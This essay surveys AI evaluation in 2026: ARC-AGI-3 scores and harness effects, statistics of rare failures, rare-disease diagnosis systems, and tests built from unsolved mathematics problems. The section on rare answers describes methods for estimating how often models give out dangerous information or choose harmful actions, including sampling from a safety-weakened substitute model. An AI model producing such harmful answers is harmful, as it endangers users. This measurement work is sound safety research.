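(h / a)²

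where a is the number of actions the model took and h is a human baseline, with h/a capped at 1.15. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, finishing only the first three at human speed earns 6/15, or 40%.

The foundation states that people can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two of them finished it. The baseline also includes only people who completed the level, so a score of 100% represents the performance of successful players rather than typical ones. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored about 48% on the public games.

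Efficiency matters because search can solve levels without much understanding. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that had no training. It recorded every screen it reached and the actions it had tried there, then explored the most promising untried actions. On six preview games it solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels, far more than the language models of the time.

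### Six months of ARC-AGI-3 scores

The following scores are for the semi-private games under ARC Prize's standard conditions, with March's result as the foundation rescored it in April.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

GPT-5.5, released between the first two, scored only 0.4%. ARC Prize obtained Astra's headline 99.9% with a second setup.

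The two setups differ in the harness, the software around a model that controls what it remembers and which tools it can use. Under the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes down. The harness discards the model's hidden reasoning after every move, and it cuts the oldest part of the game record once the record passes 175,000 characters. The provider-adapter harness preserves the hidden reasoning and replaces old history with a summary, as OpenAI does in its products.

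OpenAI had tried both changes on GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many tokens. Under the older setup, it had to work out the game again at every move.

Under the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six reasoning settings, including the one with no extra reasoning. That setting should leave little hidden reasoning to preserve, so the adapter probably helped there mostly by keeping a better record of the game.

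### What a fast rise can show

The adapter raised Astra's score by 37 points, which gives a rough measure of how much the software contributed. Switching from Sol to Astra under the same standard harness raised the score by 55 points. Better memory therefore can't account for most of the improvement between the two models. Both effects could be smaller or larger on tasks that depend less on remembering a long series of moves.

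Whether the help was fair depends on what the software contains. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that researchers at Duke University designed around three public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one other public game, but the score stayed at 0% on another game. The model could evidently read the screen and play when given the right strategy, but people had supplied that strategy, and it worked only on some games.

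OpenAI's adapter differs because it contains no advice about the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes a statement in which Chollet rejected harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepted general settings that every customer can use. On that view, 99.9% is a legitimate result for Astra with its normal memory.

The Next Web reports complaints that OpenAI altered several published scores around the launch. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call the practice "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves. For ARC-AGI-3, an early draft gave 98.6% and the final announcement gave 99.9%. Both figures match runs in ARC Prize's table, at different reasoning settings. Choosing the higher score changed the result by 1.3 percentage points, far less than the choice of harness did.

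Training aimed at the format is harder to rule out. Once the public games appeared, a developer could have generated thousands of imitations and trained a model on them. The experience with the grids suggests that keeping the test games private would not prevent this, though the different mechanics in the private games should have made such training less effective. No public evidence shows that OpenAI did this with Astra, but outsiders can't inspect its training data.

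Astra's play gives some reason to think it learned during the games. ARC Prize found that it invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which steps came next. When researchers also let it run code in a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols as it encountered them. Training on similar games could have taught it to work this way, but it still had to discover each game's rules.

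The foundation had expected models to need many more actions than people even once they could win. It now says a leading model tends either to miss how a game works or to play it about as efficiently as a person. It called Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, though not AGI.

The result also raises doubts about the foundation's account of reasoning models. In the spring, *ARC-AGI-3* argued that such models work only where their training covers the subject well and they can get exact feedback on whether they are right. It said they were far from the kind of efficient adaptation that leads to major innovations. Six months later, Astra learned the rules of private games in fewer actions than most successful human players needed. Either good reasoning now depends less on knowledge of the subject than the foundation thought, or Astra's training covered this kind of game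 more thoroughly than anyone outside OpenAI knows.

Efficiency can be measured in money as well as in actions. Astra's best run under the standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

A test in an unannounced format would help separate broad ability from preparation for ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI cites an informal demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomized challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended. But the web is full of advice about the first *Slay the Spire*, and a demonstration that someone chose to share doesn't show how often the model fails. A stronger test would use many new games with no published examples or well-known predecessors, and run each model on them before its developer could train on anything similar.

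## Rare cases in medical and other practical use

A test score is an average, so rare cases hardly affect it. Suppose 2% of the questions people ask a medical assistant concern rare diseases, and a model answers 99% of the common questions correctly but only 40% of the rare ones. Its overall accuracy is 97.8%. If an update raised its accuracy on common questions to 99.5% and lowered it on rare ones to 16%, the overall figure would still be 97.8%. A hospital that looked only at this figure would not notice that the model had become much worse for patients with rare diseases.

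### The rule of three

Even a perfect test result leaves room for rare failures. If a system fails at a rate p, it gets through n independent tests without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. A model with no failures in 1,000 tests could still have a failure rate of 0.3%, or 30,000 failures in ten million uses. To bring the limit down to one in a million, testers would need three million tests without a failure.

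The rule applies to each kind of case separately. With the mix of questions above, a test of 1,000 questions includes only 20 about rare diseases, and a perfect score on those 20 is compatible with a failure rate of about 14%. The tests must also be independent. A thousand rewordings of one question may provide little more evidence than a single question, since a model that can answer one version can probably answer most of the others.

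The bound on the failure rate holds only if the tests resemble actual use. If none of the 1,000 test patients had a rare disease, a perfect score puts no limit on the failure rate for patients who have one.

Driverless cars, another kind of learned system, show a similar gap between average performance and performance in rare cases. Operators report that their cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but some cars have been recalled because they could drive into flooded lanes or closed construction zones. Few miles involve a flood, so such failures barely change the average. Cars in one fleet usually run the same software, so if one car misjudges a flooded lane, the others will probably misjudge similar lanes. But a software update can correct the whole fleet at once.

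### Doctors, older software and chatbots

A disease counts as rare if it affects fewer than one person in 2,000. There are more than 7,000 such diseases, and together they affect over 300 million people. Even a specialist will never see a case of most of these diseases.

In *A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases*, Mao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the diagnoses of 50 doctors with those of ChatGPT and PhenoBrain, a set of statistical programs that ranks diseases by how well they fit a patient's symptoms. The table gives the share of cases in which the first diagnosis was correct.

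| Department | PhenoBrain | Doctors | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paediatrics | 73% | 53% | 40% |
| Neurology | 60% | 53% | 7% |
| Nephrology | 53% | 12% | 13% |
| Cardiology | 20% | 53% | 47% |
| Haematology | 40% | 32% | 13% |
| Average | 49% | 41% | 24% |

PhenoBrain had the best average but was the worst of the three in cardiology. The software scores are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each department probably contributed only about 15 cases, and the differences between departments are uncertain. External assistance raised the doctors' average to 45%.

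ChatGPT's poor result was typical of language models at the time. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, found that language models still diagnosed rare diseases less accurately than older specialist software. Researchers have since built systems in which a language model uses such software as one of its tools.

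### DeepRare

In *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested DeepRare, the best-known of these systems, on thousands of past cases. The version of the paper that Nature published in February 2026 gives the number of diseases covered as 2,919. DeepRare takes a list of symptoms in a standard vocabulary, searches medical databases, the web and a bank of 67,795 earlier cases, and has a language model propose diagnoses. It then looks up each proposed disease and checks it against the patient's symptoms. If it rules out every candidate, it starts again with a wider search.

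The researchers compared DeepRare with five doctors, each with at least ten years' experience of rare diseases, on 163 patients from Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai. Both worked from the same list of symptoms, and the doctors could use search engines and reference works but no AI tools. DeepRare's first diagnosis was correct for 64.4% of patients, compared with an average of 54.6% for the doctors. With so few patients, DeepRare's score has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so its lead is probably real but the size of the lead is uncertain.

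The doctors in the comparison could not examine or question the patients as they normally would, and the Xinhua records listed only four symptoms per patient on average. DeepRare's case bank also included 4,845 earlier patients from the same hospital, whose records the doctors presumably could not search. Zhao and colleagues report a wider lead for DeepRare when each side could list five diagnoses, at 78.5% against 65.6%. This comparison favours DeepRare because it always gave five, while the doctors were told to give fewer if they felt confident.

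Across seven public datasets, DeepRare's average accuracy was 57%. The best standalone language model in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, averaged 33%. These averages weight each dataset equally, so 40 cases taken from research papers count as much as 1,875 hospital patients in Boston, on whom DeepRare scored only 29%. If every case counts equally, DeepRare's accuracy is about 44% and Claude's is about 28%.

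Zhao and colleagues also separately analyzed diseases with ten or fewer test cases. DeepRare diagnosed more than 80% of the cases correctly for 31.8% of these diseases, while DeepSeek-V3, the language model it uses by default, did so for 23.5%. Many of the diseases had only one test case, so exceeding 80% often meant diagnosing a single patient correctly. The number of test cases is also a poor guide to how rare a disease is in the population.

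### Whether the cases were already in print

Three of the public datasets came from published papers, which the language models may have seen in training. The researchers removed exact copies of test cases from DeepRare's case bank, but its web search could still find the original reports.

They also tested how much DeepRare depends on similar past cases. The table shows how often the first diagnosis was correct.

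| Test cases | Language model alone | With similar past cases | Full DeepRare |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME, from papers (40) | 2.5% | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| RAMEDIS, from case reports (624) | 35.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% |
| LIRICAL, from papers (370) | 31.1% | 41.4% | 51.6% |
| HMS, from a German hospital (88) | 47.7% | 47.7% | 54.5% |
| Xinhua patients whose disease is not in the case bank (153) | 26.1% | 30.7% | 37.3% |

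The language model was GPT-4o for the first four rows and DeepSeek-V3 for the last. On MME and RAMEDIS, most of the improvement came from finding patients who closely resembled the test patient. Finding similar patients is useful in a clinic, but we can infer little from these gains about how the system handles an unfamiliar disease.

The last row is a better test of that. DeepRare scored 37% there, compared with 58% on all 975 Xinhua test patients. DeepSeek-V3 alone also fell, from 42% to 26%, so these diseases were harder even without the case bank. The Xinhua records were private, so the models are less likely to have trained on them.

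### What helped, and what went wrong

Genetic data made a bigger difference than the choice of language model. Adding genetic test results raised DeepRare's accuracy from 39.9% to 69.1% on 168 Xinhua patients, and from 33.3% to 63.6% on 162 patients in Hunan. Exomiser, an older variant-ranking program that DeepRare uses, scored 55.9% and 58.0% on the same patients. Without genetic data, DeepRare's average on the public datasets ranged from 50% to 57% depending on the language model it used. All the models in the study date from February 2025 or earlier, so a newer one might do better without any tools.

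Missing knowledge caused few of DeepRare's mistakes. Three specialists reviewed 200 cases in which the correct disease was not among its five suggestions and attributed only 2.5% of them to factual errors. In 41% of the cases, DeepRare had weighed the symptoms badly, for example by giving too much importance to a common antibody and too little to a very low enzyme level. In another 38.5%, it had chosen a disease with nearly the same symptoms. A list of symptoms may not be enough to separate such diseases, however good the model is.

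Training a model on more diagnosed cases does not reliably help with unfamiliar ones. In *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), Zheng, Sun and colleagues found that fine-tuning improved diagnosis for patients like those in the training data but often made it worse for other groups, including rare-disease patients from Xinhua. They suspect the model memorized links between particular symptoms and diseases. A system they trained with reinforcement learning to look for evidence did better on the other groups.

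Most of these studies start with patients who are known to have a rare disease, but a family doctor first has to notice that a patient's disease might be rare. Zhao and colleagues built a screening module for this and tested it on a group in which 20% of people had a rare disease. It was 94% accurate, found 86% of the rare cases and wrongly flagged about 4% of everyone else. At the same error rates, if 1% of a clinic's patients had a rare disease, only about one in six flagged patients would have one.

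### Rare answers to ordinary questions

In all these medical examples, the input is rare. A model can also, on rare occasions, fail on an ordinary input, because it usually chooses each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns. It might answer a common question properly 99,999 times and then give a dangerous answer.

Models that fail equally often can need different remedies. Suppose two models each fail once in 10,000 uses. One always fails on one kind of prompt, which makes up one in 10,000 of all prompts. The other fails on one in 10,000 of its answers to any prompt. Asking three times and taking the majority answer would remove nearly all of the second model's failures, but it would not help the first model. The first model's developer would need to find the prompts that cause the failures.

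Small probabilities also add up over many prompts, by the same arithmetic as pass@k. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is about 63%. Measuring such a low failure rate directly would take millions of answers, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate it from far fewer.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts

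Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use more information than whether each test passed or failed. For every test prompt, they measure the probability that the model will produce the unwanted behaviour, even if it has not yet done so. They call this the elicitation probability. Let Q(n) be the level that one prompt in n exceeds. They found that the highest levels roughly follow

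−log Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants, which they fit to the ten most failure-prone prompts in the test.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves when the number of prompts grows tenfold, so the formula predicts 10⁻² for one prompt in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for one in 100,000. A test with one answer to each of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly show no failures, but the worst of 100,000 prompts would produce a failure about one time in ten.

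The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tried this on Claude models from 2024. They forecast how likely the models were to give out dangerous information and to choose harmful actions in multiple-choice scenarios. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from the prompt most likely to draw out dangerous information among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all test sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts were too low 72% of the time.

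Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific bad answer, which researchers can calculate from the token probabilities without waiting for the model to produce it. But a real user could get the same information in many wordings, so in a smaller experiment Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or more answers per prompt and counted any that contained the key information. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half its attempts.

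A line through ten points is sensitive to which prompts are in the test. The largest forecasts covered hundreds of thousands of prompts, but popular models handle billions, and nobody has checked the formula at that scale. Like the rule of three, the formula assumes that test prompts come from the same distribution as real ones, but Jones and colleagues point out that attackers change their prompts when earlier ones fail and that people find new uses for models.

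### Importance sampling

Another approach, called importance sampling, is to sample from a substitute model that fails often, then correct for the difference. Each failure gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the substitute. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of samples.

Suppose a prompt has two possible bad answers, A and B, and a tester draws 100 answers from a substitute model with weaker safety training.

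| Bad answer | Probability in original | Probability in substitute | Weight | Expected count in 100 | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.006% | 30% | 0.0002 | 30 | 0.006 |
| B | 0.004% | 10% | 0.0004 | 10 | 0.004 |

The weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by 100 gives an estimate of 0.01%, which matches the original model's true failure rate. A hundred answers from the original model would have had only a 1% chance of including a failure. Real cases have far too many possible bad answers to list, but the tester only needs to calculate weights for the ones that come up.

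The method can go wrong if the substitute makes a mistake much less often than the original does. Suppose the original also gives a bad answer C with a probability of 0.01%, but the substitute gives it with a probability of only 0.001%. A sample of 100 will almost never include C, so the estimate will usually be half the true rate. If C does turn up, its weight of 10 will push the estimate above 10%.

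Angell, Singhal and colleagues tested importance sampling on harmful requests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). For most requests, 1,000 weighted samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones. But 10,000 ordinary samples cannot confirm very low rates because, by the rule of three, even zero failures among them would be compatible with a failure rate of 0.03%.

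Pernice and Aranguri instead blended a small model, Qwen 3 4B, with a version of it that rarely refuses requests. They measured how often several blends complied with harmful requests, fitted a line to the logarithms of these rates, and extended it to the original model. This method matched ordinary sampling at identifying requests that would succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts, while using up to 30 times fewer answers. It also did better than importance sampling. But they tested only one model, and the logarithms may not follow a straight line for others.

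A method from statistical physics avoids the need for a second model. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, a presentation at the machine-learning conference ICML, give each answer x a score φ(x) and sample from

p_λ(x) = e^(−λφ(x)) p(x) / Z(λ)

where p(x) is the answer's normal probability and Z(λ) makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A negative λ makes high-scoring answers more common. Z(λ) is unknown, so the researchers can't draw from this distribution directly. They start with an ordinary answer, generate a changed version, and decide at random whether to keep it, with better odds for higher scores. After many steps, the answers follow the new distribution, and reweighting them gives their original frequencies.

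Their example scores how complex a text is. Starting from "The sky is", the procedure always accepted a change that made the sentence more complex, and had a 0.87 probability of accepting one that made it slightly simpler. To find dangerous answers this way, testers would need a score that rises gradually as an answer becomes more dangerous. A simple pass or fail would provide little guidance for the search until it had already found a failure.

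All these methods start from a set of prompts, so they can't show how a model handles kinds of requests that nobody thought to include. A developer with records of what users ask could at least apply the Good–Turing estimate to those records to judge how common such requests are.

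## Unsolved questions whose answers can be checked

If nobody has solved a problem, no training text contains its solution, so a model that solves it can't be reciting. This makes an open problem a stricter test than an altered riddle. The test only works if people can check an answer they didn't already know, as they can with a proof, a program, or a prediction about a date that has passed.

### What a solved open problem proves

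A problem listed as open may already have a solution that the list's keepers have missed. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" there means only that he doesn't know of a solution, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. GPT-5 had helped him by searching the literature and finding solutions in published papers he had overlooked.

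A problem can also be open even though a closely related one has been solved. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change to a known method that everyone had missed. Many of the Erdős problems that AI systems had solved by August 2026 were obscure, and their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Bloom makes an exception for a few, including the unit distance conjecture, a famous geometry problem that an OpenAI model settled in May 2026. Experts may need a long time to decide whether a proof contains a new idea or repackages old ones.

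Selective reporting can hide how often a system fails. A system that solves 1% of the problems it tries will solve about ten if it tries a thousand. If its developer announces only those ten, outsiders can't distinguish it from a system that tried ten problems and solved them all. OpenAI published ten mathematical results in August 2026 and put the cost of each below $2,000, but Willison (2026) noticed that it did not state how many problems had used up $2,000 without being solved. People may also have chosen the problems or suggested approaches. A proof can be correct regardless, but without this information a prospective user can't judge how likely the next attempt is to succeed.

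### Five hundred unanswered questions

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a test from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They began with about three million unanswered posts on 80 sites and kept the 33,916 that were at least two years old, had no answers at all, and had attracted enough views and votes. One language model then attempted each question, and another estimated whether the attempt was correct and whether an expert could solve the question. Filtering on these estimates left 7,685 questions, from which human reviewers chose 500.

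Most of the questions concern mathematics, science or computing, but some ask for things like the title of a book whose plot the asker half remembers. Somebody presumably knows that title, so "unanswered" describes the set more accurately than "unsolved", and a model with a search engine might find some of the answers. Nie and colleagues accept this, because the person who asked would still be glad to have the answer.

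With no answer key, the researchers relied on validators, which judge a proposed answer without knowing the correct one. Their main validator runs OpenAI's model o3 through three stages:

- It guesses from the answer what the question was and compares the guess with the real question, which catches answers that miss the point.
- It looks for factual and logical errors.
- It judges whether the answer is correct and complete.

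Each stage runs three times, and a single rejection is enough to fail the answer.

The best model's answers passed the validator on 15% of the questions. At least one model's answer passed on 144 questions. Experts or the original askers could check 91 of these and confirmed 10, of which six were in mathematics and one each in physics, programming, statistics and vintage computing. Many of the wrong answers cited nonexistent references that the validator did not detect. If the remaining 53 questions had the same success rate, the models would have solved about 16 of the 500, or 3%. The models were from 2025 and included o3-pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer ones should do better, but someone still has to check their answers.

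### Judging answers and producing them

Nie and colleagues tested the validators on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions with known answers. o3 answered 20% of them correctly but was right 65% of the time when it judged other models' answers. As models got stronger, their accuracy at judging rose faster than their accuracy at answering. The researchers see this as a reason to build validators for unsolved questions.

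The comparison makes the validators look better than they are. Judging is a yes-or-no task, so random guessing would score 50%. Most of the answers were wrong, so a validator that rejected everything would have beaten o3's 65%. In the researchers' main comparison of validators, about 65 of the 500 answers were right, so rejecting all of them would have given an accuracy of 87%, compared with 85.4% for the best validator.

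The rates at which a validator approves right answers and wrong answers are more informative, and we can calculate both from the figures Nie and colleagues published.

| Validator | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Share of approved answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, simple prompt | 97% | 87% | 14% |
| o3, simple prompt | 78% | 45% | 21% |
| o3, three stages | 34% | 11% | 31% |
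| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three stages, both must approve | 25% | 6% | 40% |

o3 could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, an improvement on the weaker o3-mini, which approved almost everything. But even the strictest validator was wrong in 60% of its approvals, and it rejected three-quarters of the right answers. Making a validator stricter didn't always help. With five checks per stage instead of three, o3 approved fewer right answers, and a smaller share of its approvals were right.

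As with screening for rare diseases, an approval becomes less reliable as right answers become rarer. If only one proposed answer in a hundred is right, about 3% of the answers that the three-stage version of o3 approves will be right. This effect probably explains much of the drop in that share from 31% on the exam questions to 11% (10 of 91) on the unanswered ones.

Validators with simple prompts also overrated answers from their own model or closely related ones. The three-stage version of o3 largely removed this bias. But model rankings varied so much between validators that Nie and colleagues advise against using validators alone to rank models on unsolved questions.

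### Sixty-eight Erdős problems on a fixed budget

A proof written in Lean avoids most of this trouble, since the checker almost never accepts a wrong proof. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, an organization that measures AI progress, built a test with Bloom that uses Lean proofs. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems then open, picking ones whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove the conjecture or its negation in Lean. It gets one attempt, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but it can consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

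A separate program then checks that the proof establishes exactly the given statement and assumes nothing extra. Since the problems and the budget are fixed in advance and nobody helps the model, the failures count as much as the successes.

GPT-6 Astra's two solutions, mentioned earlier, came from this test. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none of its problems. One of Astra's solutions was to problem 74, which concerns networks of points joined by lines, in which joined points must have different colours. Erdős and two colleagues asked about networks where any finite part can be coloured with two colours after a few lines are removed. They suspected that such a network could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly the number of removed lines grew with the size of the part. Astra proved that if this number grows slowly enough, three colours are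 always enough.

If every failed attempt stops at $300, a full run costs about $20,000, or roughly $10,000 per solution. Epoch AI's further attempts with Astra, which used larger budgets and varying settings, suggest that spending another $10,000 would not buy another solution.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
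| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

Astra solved two problems on every attempt and never solved most of the others, so its 3% success rate is not its chance of solving each problem. A second run would probably have solved the same two again. However, three failures in a row on a problem are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 63% on that problem, so a few more attempts might well solve some of the 56. All the attempts cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved.

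Problem 1 is the oldest of the five and dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It asks for n whole numbers such that no two different selections from them have the same sum. The powers of two have this property. For example, every selection from 1, 2 and 4 has a different sum. Erdős conjectured that the largest of the n numbers could never be smaller than some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the fraction can be arbitrarily small if n is large enough. Bloom found the argument easier to follow after rewriting it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points. He and Adamczewski note that experts have not yet properly digested any of the five proofs.

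The scores may understate what the models can do, since a model can find a correct argument and then fail to write it in Lean. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the solution to the unit distance problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked.

Models do much better on more ordinary problems. Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute problems they have solved but never published. In its second round, on 7 of the 10 problems, expert referees gave a passing grade to at least one of four AI systems. Those problems were known to have short proofs, whereas a conjecture of Erdős may not have one.

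The September score was soon out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, with or without AI, and that many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive subscription. Dividing 372 by 4,000 suggests a success rate of about 9%. The figure is rough because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, and one family may cover several problems. Outsiders couldn't make even this estimate for the ten results in August, because they didn't know how many problems the model had been given. The company kept its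 prompts private, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. OpenAI warned that some of the rest could contain errors, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts.

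Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but OpenAI found these problems in its own review, and outsiders had hardly started reading. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch he expects more errors to turn up. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

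Lean removes the need to trust the model, but as SiliconANGLE (2026) notes, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem. The two can differ. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project that ran a proof-searching agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. The agent settled nine statements, but only four problems without qualification. In one case, it proved the claim under one meaning of "density" and disproved it under another, and the claim is still open under a third.

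A verified proof may also be unreadable. The manuscripts include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that the proof had a Lean certificate but that apparently no human had yet understood it. He said the same of almost all the other proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for many years, told him the proof read like the work of someone on psychedelics.

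A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) gave some of the papers to GPT-5.6 Sol, whose output described at least one prominent result as "a serious hallucination". That verdict is weak evidence about whether the result is correct, because validators often make mistakes on hard questions.

OpenAI announced three further results on 26 October. One disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which puts a limit on how fast any program can solve certain logic puzzles. Another is a claimed proof that Yang–Mills theory, the equations behind three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. The table shows where the best-known results stood in mid-November, including the Navier–Stokes proof from September.

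| Result | Lean proof | What experts have concluded | What remains unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes equations, with an outside force | Yes | A Cambridge team believes the Lean code reflects a real solution | The written paper, which gives a different argument from the code |
| Yang–Mills theory exists | Yes | Five physicists agree that the Lean code addresses the right problem | The 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI has not released |
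| Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | Yes | Two of the hypothesis's authors are studying the result but do not certify it | Independent confirmation |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Yes | Almost nobody had understood the proof in early October | Whether the written argument is sound |
| Manuscripts without a Lean version | No | A few specialists have read a few of them | Whether they are correct |

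Anders Hansen's team made the Cambridge finding, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes their work. Hansen thinks the mismatch is probably not fatal, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If they did, no program has checked the proof in the paper.

The physicists reached their verdict on 10 November by comparing the Lean code with the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" the long written proof. OpenAI had convened the committee. The day before the announcement, an independent panel of mathematicians had advised AI companies not to choose in advance who sees results first, because this leads to biased selection and borrowed reputation, according to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou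 hypotézu z roku 1999*.

### Navier–Stokes and the question of prior exposure

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians have tried to find out whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The problem carries a million-dollar prize, and its official version offers four statements to prove. In statements A and B, the flow always stays smooth when no outside force acts on the fluid. In statements C and D, the flow can break down, and a smooth outside force is allowed.

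OpenAI's model proved C and D. In its solution, a fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and a vortex shrinks and speeds up until its speed becomes infinite, while the total energy stays finite. The proof does not show whether the speed can become infinite without a force.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents (copies of the model that use tools and exchange messages) found the proof about 88 hours after the effort began. They used around 130 billion tokens on this problem alone. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

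OpenAI's staff also steered the search. When a smaller group of agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, the staff moved agents over from other prize problems and gave them that solution. The staff also passed the most useful ideas from each group to the others. A user who types the problem into a chat window is unlikely to get anything similar.

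Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the same family of problems and had solved the Euler version with an outside force. OpenAI started its effort after hearing a rumour that it later connected with them. Such a rumour is useful in itself because it suggests that a problem is within reach.

Buckmaster and Alpöge had also put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. In a statement in Smithsonian Magazine, Buckmaster said he had asked the company whether it trained the model on them and got no answer. He added, "I am not accusing anyone of anything." OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. The company cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but calls this unlikely. It also points out that the proofs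 differ significantly, and that its own Euler result has no outside force.

The two sides also disagree about how the search came to focus on the forced version, and public evidence does not establish which account is correct. Buckmaster alleges in Scientific American that OpenAI turned to that version after learning of the pair's work. OpenAI says that separate groups of agents received all the versions of the problem.

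The dispute weakens an assumption made by people who test models on open problems, that a model can't have seen an unpublished solution. Developers may train models on conversations with users, and the people closest to solving a problem are the most likely to discuss it with a model.

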